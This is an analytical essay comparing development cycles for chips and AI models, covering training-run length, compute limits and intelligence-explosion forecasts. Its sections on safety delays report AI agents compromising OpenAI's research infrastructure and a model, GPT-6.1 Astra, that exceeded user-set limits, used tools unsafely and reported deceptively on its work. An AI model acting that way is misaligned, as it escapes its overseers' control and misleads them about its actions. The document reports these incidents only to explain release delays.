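Shibo Chen, a senior architect at the chip company Tenstorrent, considers it credible that chip development time will fall to one third of today's. In *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected* (2026), he expects many advanced projects to take six to nine months. He says design problems that used to take weeks or even three months to fix now often take days, and that turnaround times for test chips are starting to fall from months towards days. He argues that hardware development will look more like software development once engineers get feedback in days.

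Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* reports that Ho similarly wants to bring hardware timelines closer to those of software. It describes AI that reads the design tools' logs overnight, finds faults and adjusts the settings.

Chen's overall forecast is plausible if everything goes well. If AI cut design to one month, masks, wafers and packaging took 127 days (the fast case), and validation took three months, the total would be about eight months. A quick respin of three months would bring it to 11, just outside Chen's range but about a third of the 34 months for a conventional project. If Rapidus met its 15-day target for hot lots, a project without a respin would take about six and a half months.

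Three months of validation may be too little, though. OpenAI planned about seven months between Jalapeño's first silicon and its first deployment. Meta expects the MTIA 500 to take about 14 months to get from finished design to data centres, even with reused parts and a good simulator.

The claim about test chips has much less support. Chen gives no data and names no company, factory or process. To finish 80 layers in three days, a fab would have to complete each layer in 54 minutes. With 1,000 steps, that leaves an average of a little over four minutes per step, but exposing a 25-wafer lot once takes about six. A lot of one or two wafers would be faster, but some deposition and heating steps would still take too long.

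Even Rapidus's 24-day transistor test and Commodore's rushed graphics chip were slower than this, and both were far simpler than a modern processor.

Engineers can sometimes get an answer in days if they don't need a complete new chip. They can load a changed design into an FPGA prototype in hours, or add one or two layers of wiring to stored wafers in a few days if the masks already exist. New masks would add a week or two, but a laboratory could avoid them by drawing the pattern directly on the wafer with an electron beam. Chen also mentions faster real-world tests that replace long simulations, so he may partly mean methods like these.

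## How long AI training runs and experiments take, and why

AI researchers also have to wait for results, although training a model requires no masks or wafers. Small experiments take hours or days, and the largest training runs take months. Laboratories choose most of the length of these large runs. In 2024 a model with about 400 billion parameters took two months to train, but the physical minimum for a model of that size is a few hours.

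### The stages of training

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) throughout a huge collection of text. For each batch of text, the training software compares the predictions with the real tokens and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Each adjustment is one update. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but doesn't yet follow instructions reliably.

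In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and further updates to the model make successful kinds of attempt more likely. Before release, the laboratory tests what the model can do and whether it behaves safely.

Researchers try out most ideas on small models first. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) uses the rule that the most efficient amount of text is about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 1 billion parameters therefore needs 20 billion tokens and 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. If a graphics processor (GPU) sustains 400 trillion operations a second, 64 of them train the model in 78 minutes. A model ten times the size also needs ten times as much text, so the same GPUs take 100 times as long,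 or 5.4 days.

A laboratory with enough GPUs can run many such experiments at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. The company's computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, so better tools alone don't explain the increase. The post doesn't say how long an experiment typically takes.

### Published durations

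The table shows how the largest runs have grown. The figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 and the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come from Longterm Wiki. The figures for BERT, an early Google language model, come from *Power Lines* (2025), a paper on training settings.

| Model | GPUs | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Original Transformer (2017) | 8 | 12 hours |
| BERT (2018) | – | 3 days |
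| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | About 16,000 | About 2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | More than 100,000 | No published figure found |

Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* gives the GPU count for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. OpenAI doesn't seem to have said how long the training run took, and durations for other leading models of 2026 are just as hard to find.

The best substitute is a trend from Epoch AI, which in 2025 examined 38 language models that were among the five largest when they came out and found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Extrapolated, the trend reaches 8.6 months in May 2027, which would put the largest runs of late 2026 at about seven months. According to Longterm Wiki, however, runs rarely exceed six months. Three to seven months is a reasonable guess for a leading model today.

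### The best length for a run

A laboratory that wants a finished model by a set date can start early and train for a long time, or wait for better chips and methods and train for a shorter time. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) worked out the best compromise.

Let g be the rate at which the resources available to a new run grow. A run of length L that ends on the set date has to start L earlier, so its resources are smaller by a factor of exp(−gL). The total computation is the resources multiplied by the time:

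compute ∝ L × exp(−gL)

The slope of this curve is proportional to (1 − gL) × exp(−gL). It is zero when L = 1/g, which is the best length. If resources grow fivefold a year, g is ln 5, or 1.61 per year, and the best length is 0.62 years, or about 7.5 months. The next table compares other lengths at the same growth rate.

| Length of run | Compute, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 32% |
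| 3 months | 73% |
| 6 months | 98% |
| 7.5 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 88% |
| 24 months | 35% |

The curve is quite flat around its peak. A three-month run achieves almost three quarters of the maximum, and researchers can settle its design four and a half months later than for a run of the theoretical optimum length, which gives them time for more experiments. A laboratory therefore loses little by training for less than the optimum, and much more by training for two years.

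The answer depends on what grows while the laboratory waits. Most rows below use the 2022 growth rates, and the last uses Epoch AI's 2025 update.

| What improves during the wait | Growth per year | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.3 times | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 2.3 times | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 3.7 times | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 6.4 times | 6.5 months |
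| Chips and algorithms (2025) | 4.1 times | 8.6 months |

The update assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, so the same result needs a third as much computation each year. That rate is much faster than the 2022 estimate, which came from image recognition. The best length for a training run is still very uncertain, and Epoch AI gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The update leaves out growing budgets because a laboratory can add new chips during a run, so it doesn't need to delay the start until it has more money. The training method is harder to change partway through, so better algorithms remain a reason to wait. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case with growing budgets, better algorithms and chips added during the run, for which the best run length was 10.2 months. Their opening summary also mentions a limit of less than three months, but this appears to be left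 over from before a 2023 correction.

More recent figures on chip supply lead to similar estimates. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If one laboratory's resources grew at that rate and its algorithms did not improve, the best length for a training run would be 13 months. With threefold algorithmic progress, it would be six months.

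Faster algorithmic progress also makes the best length for a training run shorter, because a longer run would use an outdated method for too long. If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, and chips kept improving at the 2025 rate, the best length would fall from 8.6 to 4.6 months.

### Do laboratories follow the formula?

The formula is more convincing as an upper limit than as a description of how laboratories decide how long to train. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared the formula with past training runs. The lengths of those runs were consistent with all of the formula's limits except the shortest, but the data didn't support its account of how researchers choose a run's length. The post also argues that two of the assumptions behind the formula are false.

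In a reply quoted with the post, Epoch AI accepts part of this. It suggests that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. It still expects a limit of about a year to hold while chips and algorithms improve as fast as they have recently.

Other considerations favour shorter runs. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a company unsure about future progress should avoid tying up its money in one long project. A company that rents its GPUs can wait until close to its deadline and then rent many more for a short time. This works only if the run needs a small part of the cloud provider's capacity, which is not true of the largest models.

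### The shortest possible run

More GPUs can shorten a run only so far, because the training software can't calculate one update until it has applied the previous one, just as a fab can't print a layer before the one below it is finished. Within each update, the calculation also has to pass through the network's layers in order, first forwards to make predictions and then backwards to work out how each parameter contributed to the error.

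The minimum time is therefore:

minimum time = (tokens / batch size) × shortest time per update

The first factor is the number of updates. For the second, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count four matrix multiplications in sequence per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. They estimate that each takes at least 9 microseconds, however small each GPU's share of the work. About half of this is the 4.5 microseconds they measured for a GPU to start and finish even a tiny multiplication. The rest is the time GPUs take to exchange results.

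Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 100 layers, trained on 8 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million:

1. The run needs 8 trillion / 4 million = 2 million updates.
2. Each update takes at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds.
3. The whole run takes at least 2 million × 3.6 milliseconds = 7,200 seconds, or two hours.

The same run needs 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. On 16,000 GPUs that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second, it would take 35 days, or 1.5 seconds per update, which is about 400 times the two-hour minimum. To finish in two hours, the laboratory would need almost 7 million GPUs working just as efficiently, but that many GPUs would be less efficient because they would spend too much time exchanging data.

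The minimum matters more for larger models because they need more text and therefore more updates. The batch size and number of layers are constant in the table, as in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's rough estimates.

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 8 trillion | 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2 hours |
| 4 trillion | 80 trillion | 1.9 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 20 hours |
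| 40 trillion | 800 trillion | 1.9 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 8 days |
| 400 trillion | 8,000 trillion | 1.9 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 83 days |

The last row is close to the 2024 paper's absolute limit of about 10<sup>31</sup> operations for a three-month run. The largest runs were growing by a factor of 4.2 a year at the time, and at that rate they would reach the limit in about seven years.

Data movement reduces efficiency before training reaches the limit set by the minimum time per update, at which extra GPUs would not help. Each GPU handles only part of the model and part of the batch, so the GPUs must combine their results for every update. As the cluster grows, each GPU does less arithmetic for every number it sends or receives. With 2024 technology, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected GPUs in a three-month run to start losing efficiency at about 10<sup>28</sup> operations. Beyond that point,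 doubling the number of GPUs would still make training roughly 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast.

Current runs are probably still below both limits. If 100,000 GPUs each sustained 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for three months, they would perform about 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, less than a tenth of the level where efficiency was expected to fall. According to the paper, the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. The fastest connections between GPUs available in 2024 would have raised the first limit to about 10<sup>30</sup> operations. Cutting the 9 microseconds to 0.9 would allow a run with 100 times as many operations in the same three months.

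### Why larger batches help only up to a point

Putting more text in each batch reduces the number of updates, but only up to a point. Each batch gives an estimate of the direction in which the parameters should move, and a larger batch makes the estimate more accurate. Once the estimate is accurate enough, more text adds almost nothing. Similarly, an opinion poll of 1,000 people is much better than a poll of ten, but asking 10 million people instead of 1 million hardly changes the result.

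McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described this in 2018. In the form that *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses, the number of updates needed to reach a given quality is:

updates = minimum updates × (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of updates. Multiplying the number of updates by the batch size gives the number of tokens processed, so the formula also shows how many more tokens faster training has to process.

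| Batch size / critical batch size | Updates / minimum | Tokens / minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

Raising the batch size from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size cuts the number of updates by a factor of 5.5 and less than doubles the computation. Another tenfold increase in batch size cuts the updates by less than half and takes 5.5 times as much computation.

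For example, *Power Lines* describes how other researchers later raised BERT's batch size from about 65,000 tokens to 4 million and, using many more chips, cut its training time from three days to 76 minutes. Training was 57 times as fast with batches 64 times as large. But they saw no further gain from doubling the batch size from 8.4 million to 16.8 million tokens. *Power Lines* predicts a critical batch size of 12 million tokens for this run, between those two sizes.

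*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a different formula, taken from earlier work, in which the critical size is 22.91 × (training tokens)<sup>0.47</sup>. This gives only 3 million for BERT's 85 billion tokens. For the 8 trillion tokens in the worked example it gives 27 million, which would reduce the minimum from two hours to 18 minutes if the run needed no extra text. However, the paper applied the formula only up to 152 billion tokens, about a fiftieth of the number in the worked example.

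The critical batch size also grows during training. At first, even a small batch is usually enough to show how to improve the model. Later the remaining errors are subtler, and it takes more text to detect them. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues therefore started with small batches and enlarged them as training went on. Their model with 1 billion parameters needed 43 per cent fewer updates than the original run and reached a slightly better result. The critical batch size followed the same trend in a model with 7 billion parameters, so small experiments can help researchers choose settings for larger runs.

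*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) argues that the 2018 theory no longer fits the way laboratories pretrain, and proposes a different relationship between updates and tokens. It also recommends changing the batch size during the run. The dispute is over where the limit lies and how to approach it, but training needs a long sequence of updates at any batch size.

### Waiting for attempts in reinforcement learning

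Updates are slower in reinforcement learning because the model has to finish its attempts before the grader can score them, and it writes each attempt one token at a time. If an attempt takes 30,000 tokens at 100 tokens a second, it lasts five minutes, and 1,000 updates in sequence take at least three and a half days. If each attempt is instead a programming task that takes eight hours, the 1,000 updates take 11 months.

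More GPUs can run more attempts at once, which makes each update more accurate but doesn't shorten the attempts. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* found that larger batches can replace sequential updates here too, though the gains flatten at the largest sizes. A laboratory can also start new attempts before applying the latest update. This keeps the GPUs busy, but the updates then rely on attempts by a slightly older version of the model.

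The length of tasks may therefore become a more serious limit than the 3.6 milliseconds a pretraining update takes. The leading laboratories could settle this with measurements, but they don't seem to publish the number of updates or the length of their reinforcement learning runs.

### Tests and pauses before release

Safety work can delay a model's release, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said the model might have critical cyber capabilities, meaning it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September further tests had confirmed the concern, and OpenAI announced stronger safeguards in *Path to Astra* (2026). The rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

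OpenAI spent those 27 days building safeguards as well as testing. It had already tested Astra during training for mistakes such as deleting data or exposing confidential information. This kind of test can run alongside training and need not delay it. But Astra also had to pass an alignment evaluation, a check for unwanted behaviour, before OpenAI's own staff could use it, according to the model's system card. That kind of test adds serial latency, because staff must wait for it.

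Training can also stop for safety reasons. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service in which its models run code during training, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and did not restart one large run until 28 August, more than five weeks after the shutdown. OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused great cost and delays to frontier research.

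In the week after OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the reinforcement learning work the company analysed, but work on other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop. Throughput was almost unchanged, but the restricted runs took longer to finish.

### Starting again from a checkpoint

Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and the other data it needs to continue. If a GPU fails, engineers replace it and resume from the last checkpoint. Failures are common in large runs. Sevilla and colleagues mention that Meta could not train its OPT model on 128 machines for more than a day or two without one. With hourly checkpoints, a crash loses half an hour of training on average, plus the time to find the fault and restart.

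Checkpoints also help when the fault is in the training. If something goes wrong on day 40 of a run and engineers notice on day 50, they can restart from the day 40 checkpoint and lose ten days. Restarting from a checkpoint can't save the run if they chose the wrong data or network design at the start.

The closest counterpart to a chip respin is retraining a model after it fails its final tests. The delay depends on which stage the laboratory has to restart from. The next table assumes five months of pretraining, two months of reinforcement learning and one month of evaluation.

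| Starting point | Work to repeat | Time |
|---|---|---|
| New base model | Everything | 8 months |
| Same base model | Reinforcement learning and evaluation | 3 months |
| Checkpoint halfway through reinforcement learning | Half the reinforcement learning, and evaluation | 2 months |

Keeping the base model saves more than 60 per cent of the time in this example, whereas keeping an accelerator's transistors and changing only its wiring saves about a quarter.

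OpenAI faced this choice with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. It cancelled the release in late September after internal tests, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. GPT-6.1 was better than GPT-6 Astra at finishing complex tasks, but worse at staying within the limits users had set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe.

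GPT-6.1 Astra was also less reliable in reporting what it had done. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, relaying Reuters, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than the earlier version. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to train a model to keep going when it meets obstacles without exceeding its permissions.

OpenAI reportedly plans to keep refining the underlying model while it looks for the cause of the problem, and later versions of GPT-6 may benefit from the work. OpenAI probably won't have to repeat the pretraining, then. The company has not said which checkpoint it will return to or when it now expects to release the model. If the engineers understand the cause, another few months of reinforcement learning and tests is plausible. If they don't, the next version could fail the same tests, and they would have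 to train it again.

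## Whether the same limit applies to AI research

The limit on AI research is similar to the one on chip development but much looser. A better training method can shorten the next training run, whereas a better chip design does not speed up fabrication. Large runs take months mainly because computing power is scarce, and serial latency accounts for only a small part of that time. But the chips that would relieve the scarcity must themselves be fabricated, so delays in chip development may still slow AI research indirectly.

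### The argument by analogy

The argument that AI research faces the same limit has three premises:

1. Each round of improvement includes a physical step that takes time, such as processing wafers or training a model.
2. More thinking, or faster thinking, does not shorten this step.
3. A new round can't start before the last one ends without losing some of its lessons.

If all three are true, the number of rounds per year has a maximum, however good the researchers are. With 100-day training runs and no time between them, a laboratory could complete three or four rounds a year.

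The argument works well for chips. An AI accelerator takes about six months to come back after tape-out, and better scheduling can shorten only the time spent in queues. Companies that overlap their projects have to start each chip before they know how well the previous one works in use.

AI research fits the premises less well. Some improvements, such as better tools for an existing model, need no training run. When a new model is necessary, better algorithms can shorten its training. If they make training four times as efficient, a laboratory can train an equally capable model in 25 days instead of 100, or train for the full 100 days and get the benefit of four times as much computation. Chip designers have no such option, because a chip with 10% less logic needs just as many mask layers.

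Researchers also keep running small experiments while a large model trains, so they can learn most things before the run ends. But they have to wait to find out how the finished model behaves, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Overlap has another drawback if AI does the research, because an older, less capable model has to do the work until the model that may replace it finishes training.

Even a firm limit on the number of rounds would limit progress only if there were also a limit on what each round could achieve. A laboratory can make up for having few rounds by running more trials in each, as a fab does with split lots, but only if it has spare compute.

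### Too little compute or too long a wait

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 GPUs and wants to test 100 unrelated ideas, each of which needs 1,000 GPUs for ten days. It can test ten ideas at a time, so it needs 100 days. Because the laboratory is limited by compute, ten times as many GPUs would let it test all 100 ideas at once and finish in ten days.

Now suppose the laboratory wants to run ten experiments, each designed using the result of the one before. These also take 100 days, but 9,000 of the GPUs stand idle. More hardware shortens this serial waiting only if the laboratory can spread each experiment over more machines.

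Unlike a fab processing a wafer, an AI laboratory can shorten a large pretraining run by adding compute. Such a run takes weeks mostly because compute is scarce, and could in theory finish in hours. Reinforcement learning on long tasks is closer to wafer processing, because extra GPUs don't shorten each attempt. Collecting real-world data could add another wait, although Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, argues that better software also reduces the amount of data a model needs.

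The distinction matters most for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without extra hardware. A laboratory in that position has to get more from the chips it has, and the dispute is over how far thinking can replace computing.

### How far thinking can replace computing

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, and laboratories respond by using 2 per cent more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough research labour can make up for a lack of compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, like taxis and drivers, and adding more of one without the other soon stops helping.

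Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, applies a standard formula to AI research:

pace of progress = (½ × K<sup>ρ</sup> + ½ × L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

K is compute and L is cognitive labour, human or artificial, both relative to today's levels. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). The table shows how many times faster research would go with more labour and the same compute.

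| ρ | Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No maximum |

The top row is Amdahl's law for a job in which the steps that take half the time speed up. Steps that follow one another, as in a chip project, therefore correspond to an elasticity of 0.5. The elasticity should be higher for researchers who can redesign their experiments to use less compute.

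Researchers at Epoch AI made the sceptical case in a post that Davidson quotes. They argued that machine learning is an experimental subject, that experiments need compute, and that new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. They knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so they pointed to other industries, where inputs are often complements. One study put the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. At that value, they argued, an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient.

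Davidson replies that the manufacturing figure is a weak guide. Manufacturing studies typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. That is already more than the 5.7-fold speedup the formula allows for unlimited labour at ρ = −0.4. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that the manufacturing value is too pessimistic.

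A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* objected that both sides make a hidden assumption about laboratories' current balance of compute and researchers. Suppose the world had today's compute but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks a tenth as fast as a typical one. If Bob applied the formula with ρ = −0.2 to his own situation, he would conclude that no number of researchers could go more than 32 times as fast as he does. Compute has grown much faster than staff in recent years, so real laboratories may also be short of researchers, in which case the maximum is higher than the table shows. This is a strong objection to the particular numbers, but any elasticity below 1 still implies a maximum.

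Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 in less than a year. In a reply under one of its posts, Epoch AI similarly took the need for compute as given and asked how much it reduces the chance of an explosion.

### What laboratories' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly. They collected estimates of staff, wages, compute and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and examined how much more compute per employee the companies used as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

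Their first model counts raw compute and gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so labour and compute are strong substitutes. The second counts near-frontier experiments, which are comparable in size to the largest training runs, and gives −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

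The results differ because the first model uses the price of raw compute, which fell, and the second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose. For example, if the price of a unit of compute halves while the largest runs grow tenfold, a near-frontier experiment costs five times as much. Laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute over the decade. In the first model, this means they were switching to the cheaper input, as happens with substitutes, while in the second they were paying more for something they couldn't replace.

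The second model also weakens one reason to expect an explosion. Better algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments of a given quality, but they improve the largest runs just as much, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Davidson answers that this number has fallen worldwide over the past ten years, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress doesn't seem to have slowed. That is good evidence against an elasticity near zero but weaker evidence against 0.7, since the laboratories' staff also grew two- to threefold a year and could have partly made up for having fewer such experiments.

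Neither estimate is reliable. The data cover only 27 combinations of company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in this ratio would do little harm if it were the same every year, but a constant ratio also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Their first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the dividing line, when they calculated compute prices differently.

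Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI later argued, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. A laboratory could give randomly chosen teams more researchers or more compute and compare what they achieve. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers or twice as much compute.

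### Whether progress would accelerate on its own

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look for a way around the problem. Whitfill and Wu are among the co-authors, and the paper calls their earlier results inconclusive. Instead of working out how labour and compute combine, it asks how much total research effort rises when AI gets slightly better. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or compute if the product of three quantities is above 1:

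- The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
- The proportional increase in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI benchmarks.
- The number of index points gained from a given proportional improvement in algorithms, about 6.5 for each unit of natural logarithm.

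The second quantity must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, below the threshold.

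The conclusion is less secure than the gap suggests. The paper also lists an estimate from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that algorithms improve tenfold a year. With that estimate and the same growth in research effort, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain were twofold, the actual figure would be only 4 per cent, not 9. They also expect this figure to rise as AI takes over more of the research.

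The condition has no term for how long a training run takes, so it can show whether progress would speed up, but not whether the next improvement takes a week or six months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), another economic model, leaves out shortages of training and experimental compute and examines only when AI can replace human researchers' thinking.

### What retraining adds

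In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimates, very roughly, that once AI has automated AI research, software has to double in efficiency five times before the pace of progress doubles. If each round of improvement includes a training run, the laboratory also has to halve the length of that run. A sixth doubling allows this, because the laboratory can then train an equally capable model with half the compute. Doubling the pace therefore takes six efficiency doublings instead of five, or about 20 per cent longer.

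In a more extreme case, where the pace would otherwise double after one doubling of efficiency, retraining means it takes two. The wait for retraining therefore matters most in the fastest scenarios. The calculation assumes that laboratories can shorten training runs freely, and Davidson says that retraining could delay an explosion much more if they can't.

The 20 per cent figure also assumes that runs have been getting shorter for some time. If AI automates research suddenly, the first runs will still be long. Davidson's simple simulation of this case starts with software improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months pass before the equations reach infinity, although real progress would reach some other limit first.

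| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the simulation, retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long but does not stop it. Some of that delay may come from having less compute for research rather than from waiting, because retraining takes half the compute that would otherwise all go to research. The simulation also retrains the model continuously, so researchers never wait for a run to finish. Separate runs with tests after each one could take longer.

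80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports a more moderate forecast that Davidson made in the same month. He thought an explosion would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one year, and might compress as many as ten. The three-year case would need no more than a few large runs.

### Ways to avoid large runs

AI researchers can often try an idea on a small model first, which is cheaper and faster than using a large one. Chip engineers do something similar with test chips, but a small chip on an advanced process needs about as many layers as a large one, so it spends about as long in the fab. This is probably the biggest difference between the two fields, because AI researchers can go through hundreds of rounds of experiments in the time a chip team waits for one round.

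But small experiments, like test chips, can miss what matters at full size. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that help most at large scale also need the most compute to find and confirm. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining algorithms have brought gains of 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, which compound to 3.4-fold and 16-fold over three years. A laboratory that experimented only on small models could reject some of its best ideas.

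Better judgement about which experiments to run would also save compute. In an Anthropic test that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. In chip verification, well-chosen tests helped IBM's engineers catch nearly all of the POWER8 processor's bugs before they had a chip, but most complex chips still need a respin because one serious fault is enough to require one. Mistakes in AI training usually do less damage, since a poorly chosen setting makes a model slightly worse, not useless. However, dangerous behaviour that appears only in the finished model can still force a laboratory to repeat months of work.

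Stopping bad runs early saves compute but doesn't shorten the good ones. Suppose a laboratory starts 16 runs of 100 days each. It stops the worst eight after 10 days, four more after 20 and two more after 40, and lets the last two finish. This takes 440 run-days instead of 1,600, but the best model still arrives on day 100. The laboratory can choose which runs to stop because a half-trained model already works well enough to test. Chip companies gain much less from stopping early. A fab can measure the layers on an unfinished wafer and find manufacturing defects, but the chip can't run a program until its wiring is complete, so most design faults can't be found before then.

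Some improvements don't need a large training run. Better prompts, tools and ways of running a model can help as soon as they pass their tests, and Davidson considers his simulation without retraining suitable for these. Chip companies get similar gains from software on finished chips, as OpenAI did with AI-written kernels for Jalapeño. But these gains are limited. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

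### When AI designs the chips

AI can also speed up its own development by designing better chips, and this loop includes every delay between tape-out and deployment. The table compares this loop with software improvements, using the earlier example of retraining a model and OpenAI's schedule for Jalapeño.

| Improvement | What has to happen first | Time before AI research benefits |
|---|---|---|
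| Faster kernel or better tools | Tests | Hours to weeks |
| More reinforcement learning on the same base model | Training and evaluation | 3 months |
| New base model | Pretraining, reinforcement learning and evaluation | 8 months |
| New chip, designed in a day | Masks, wafers, packaging, validation and installation | 13 months for the first chips, 25 for most of them |

A laboratory could complete almost four consecutive 100-day training runs in the 13 months it waits for the first chips. If it needed the new chips to train a new base model, it would wait another eight months, or 21 in all. Jalapeño is meant for running models, not pretraining them, so it could help sooner by running automated researchers or the attempts in reinforcement learning.

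These delays make newly designed chips almost irrelevant to the fastest forecasts. In Davidson's middle case with a 100-day first run, software reaches its limit after 16 months. A chip that AI designed on the first day would be available in small numbers for the last three of those months, and most of the supply would arrive nine months after software had reached its limit.

Chips already on their way would still arrive. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, the world's total AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow almost fivefold in 16 months without new designs. The maximum pace in the substitution formula is proportional to compute, so at ρ = −0.2 it would rise from 32 to about 156 times today's pace. Forecasts that hold hardware constant omit this growth.

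More capable AI also earns more money, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe this loop but leave it out of their calculation, partly because they expect it to be slower. The money can buy more chips of an existing design without waiting for a new tape-out, but the extra wafers and packages still take months to make, and factories can make them only if they have spare capacity.

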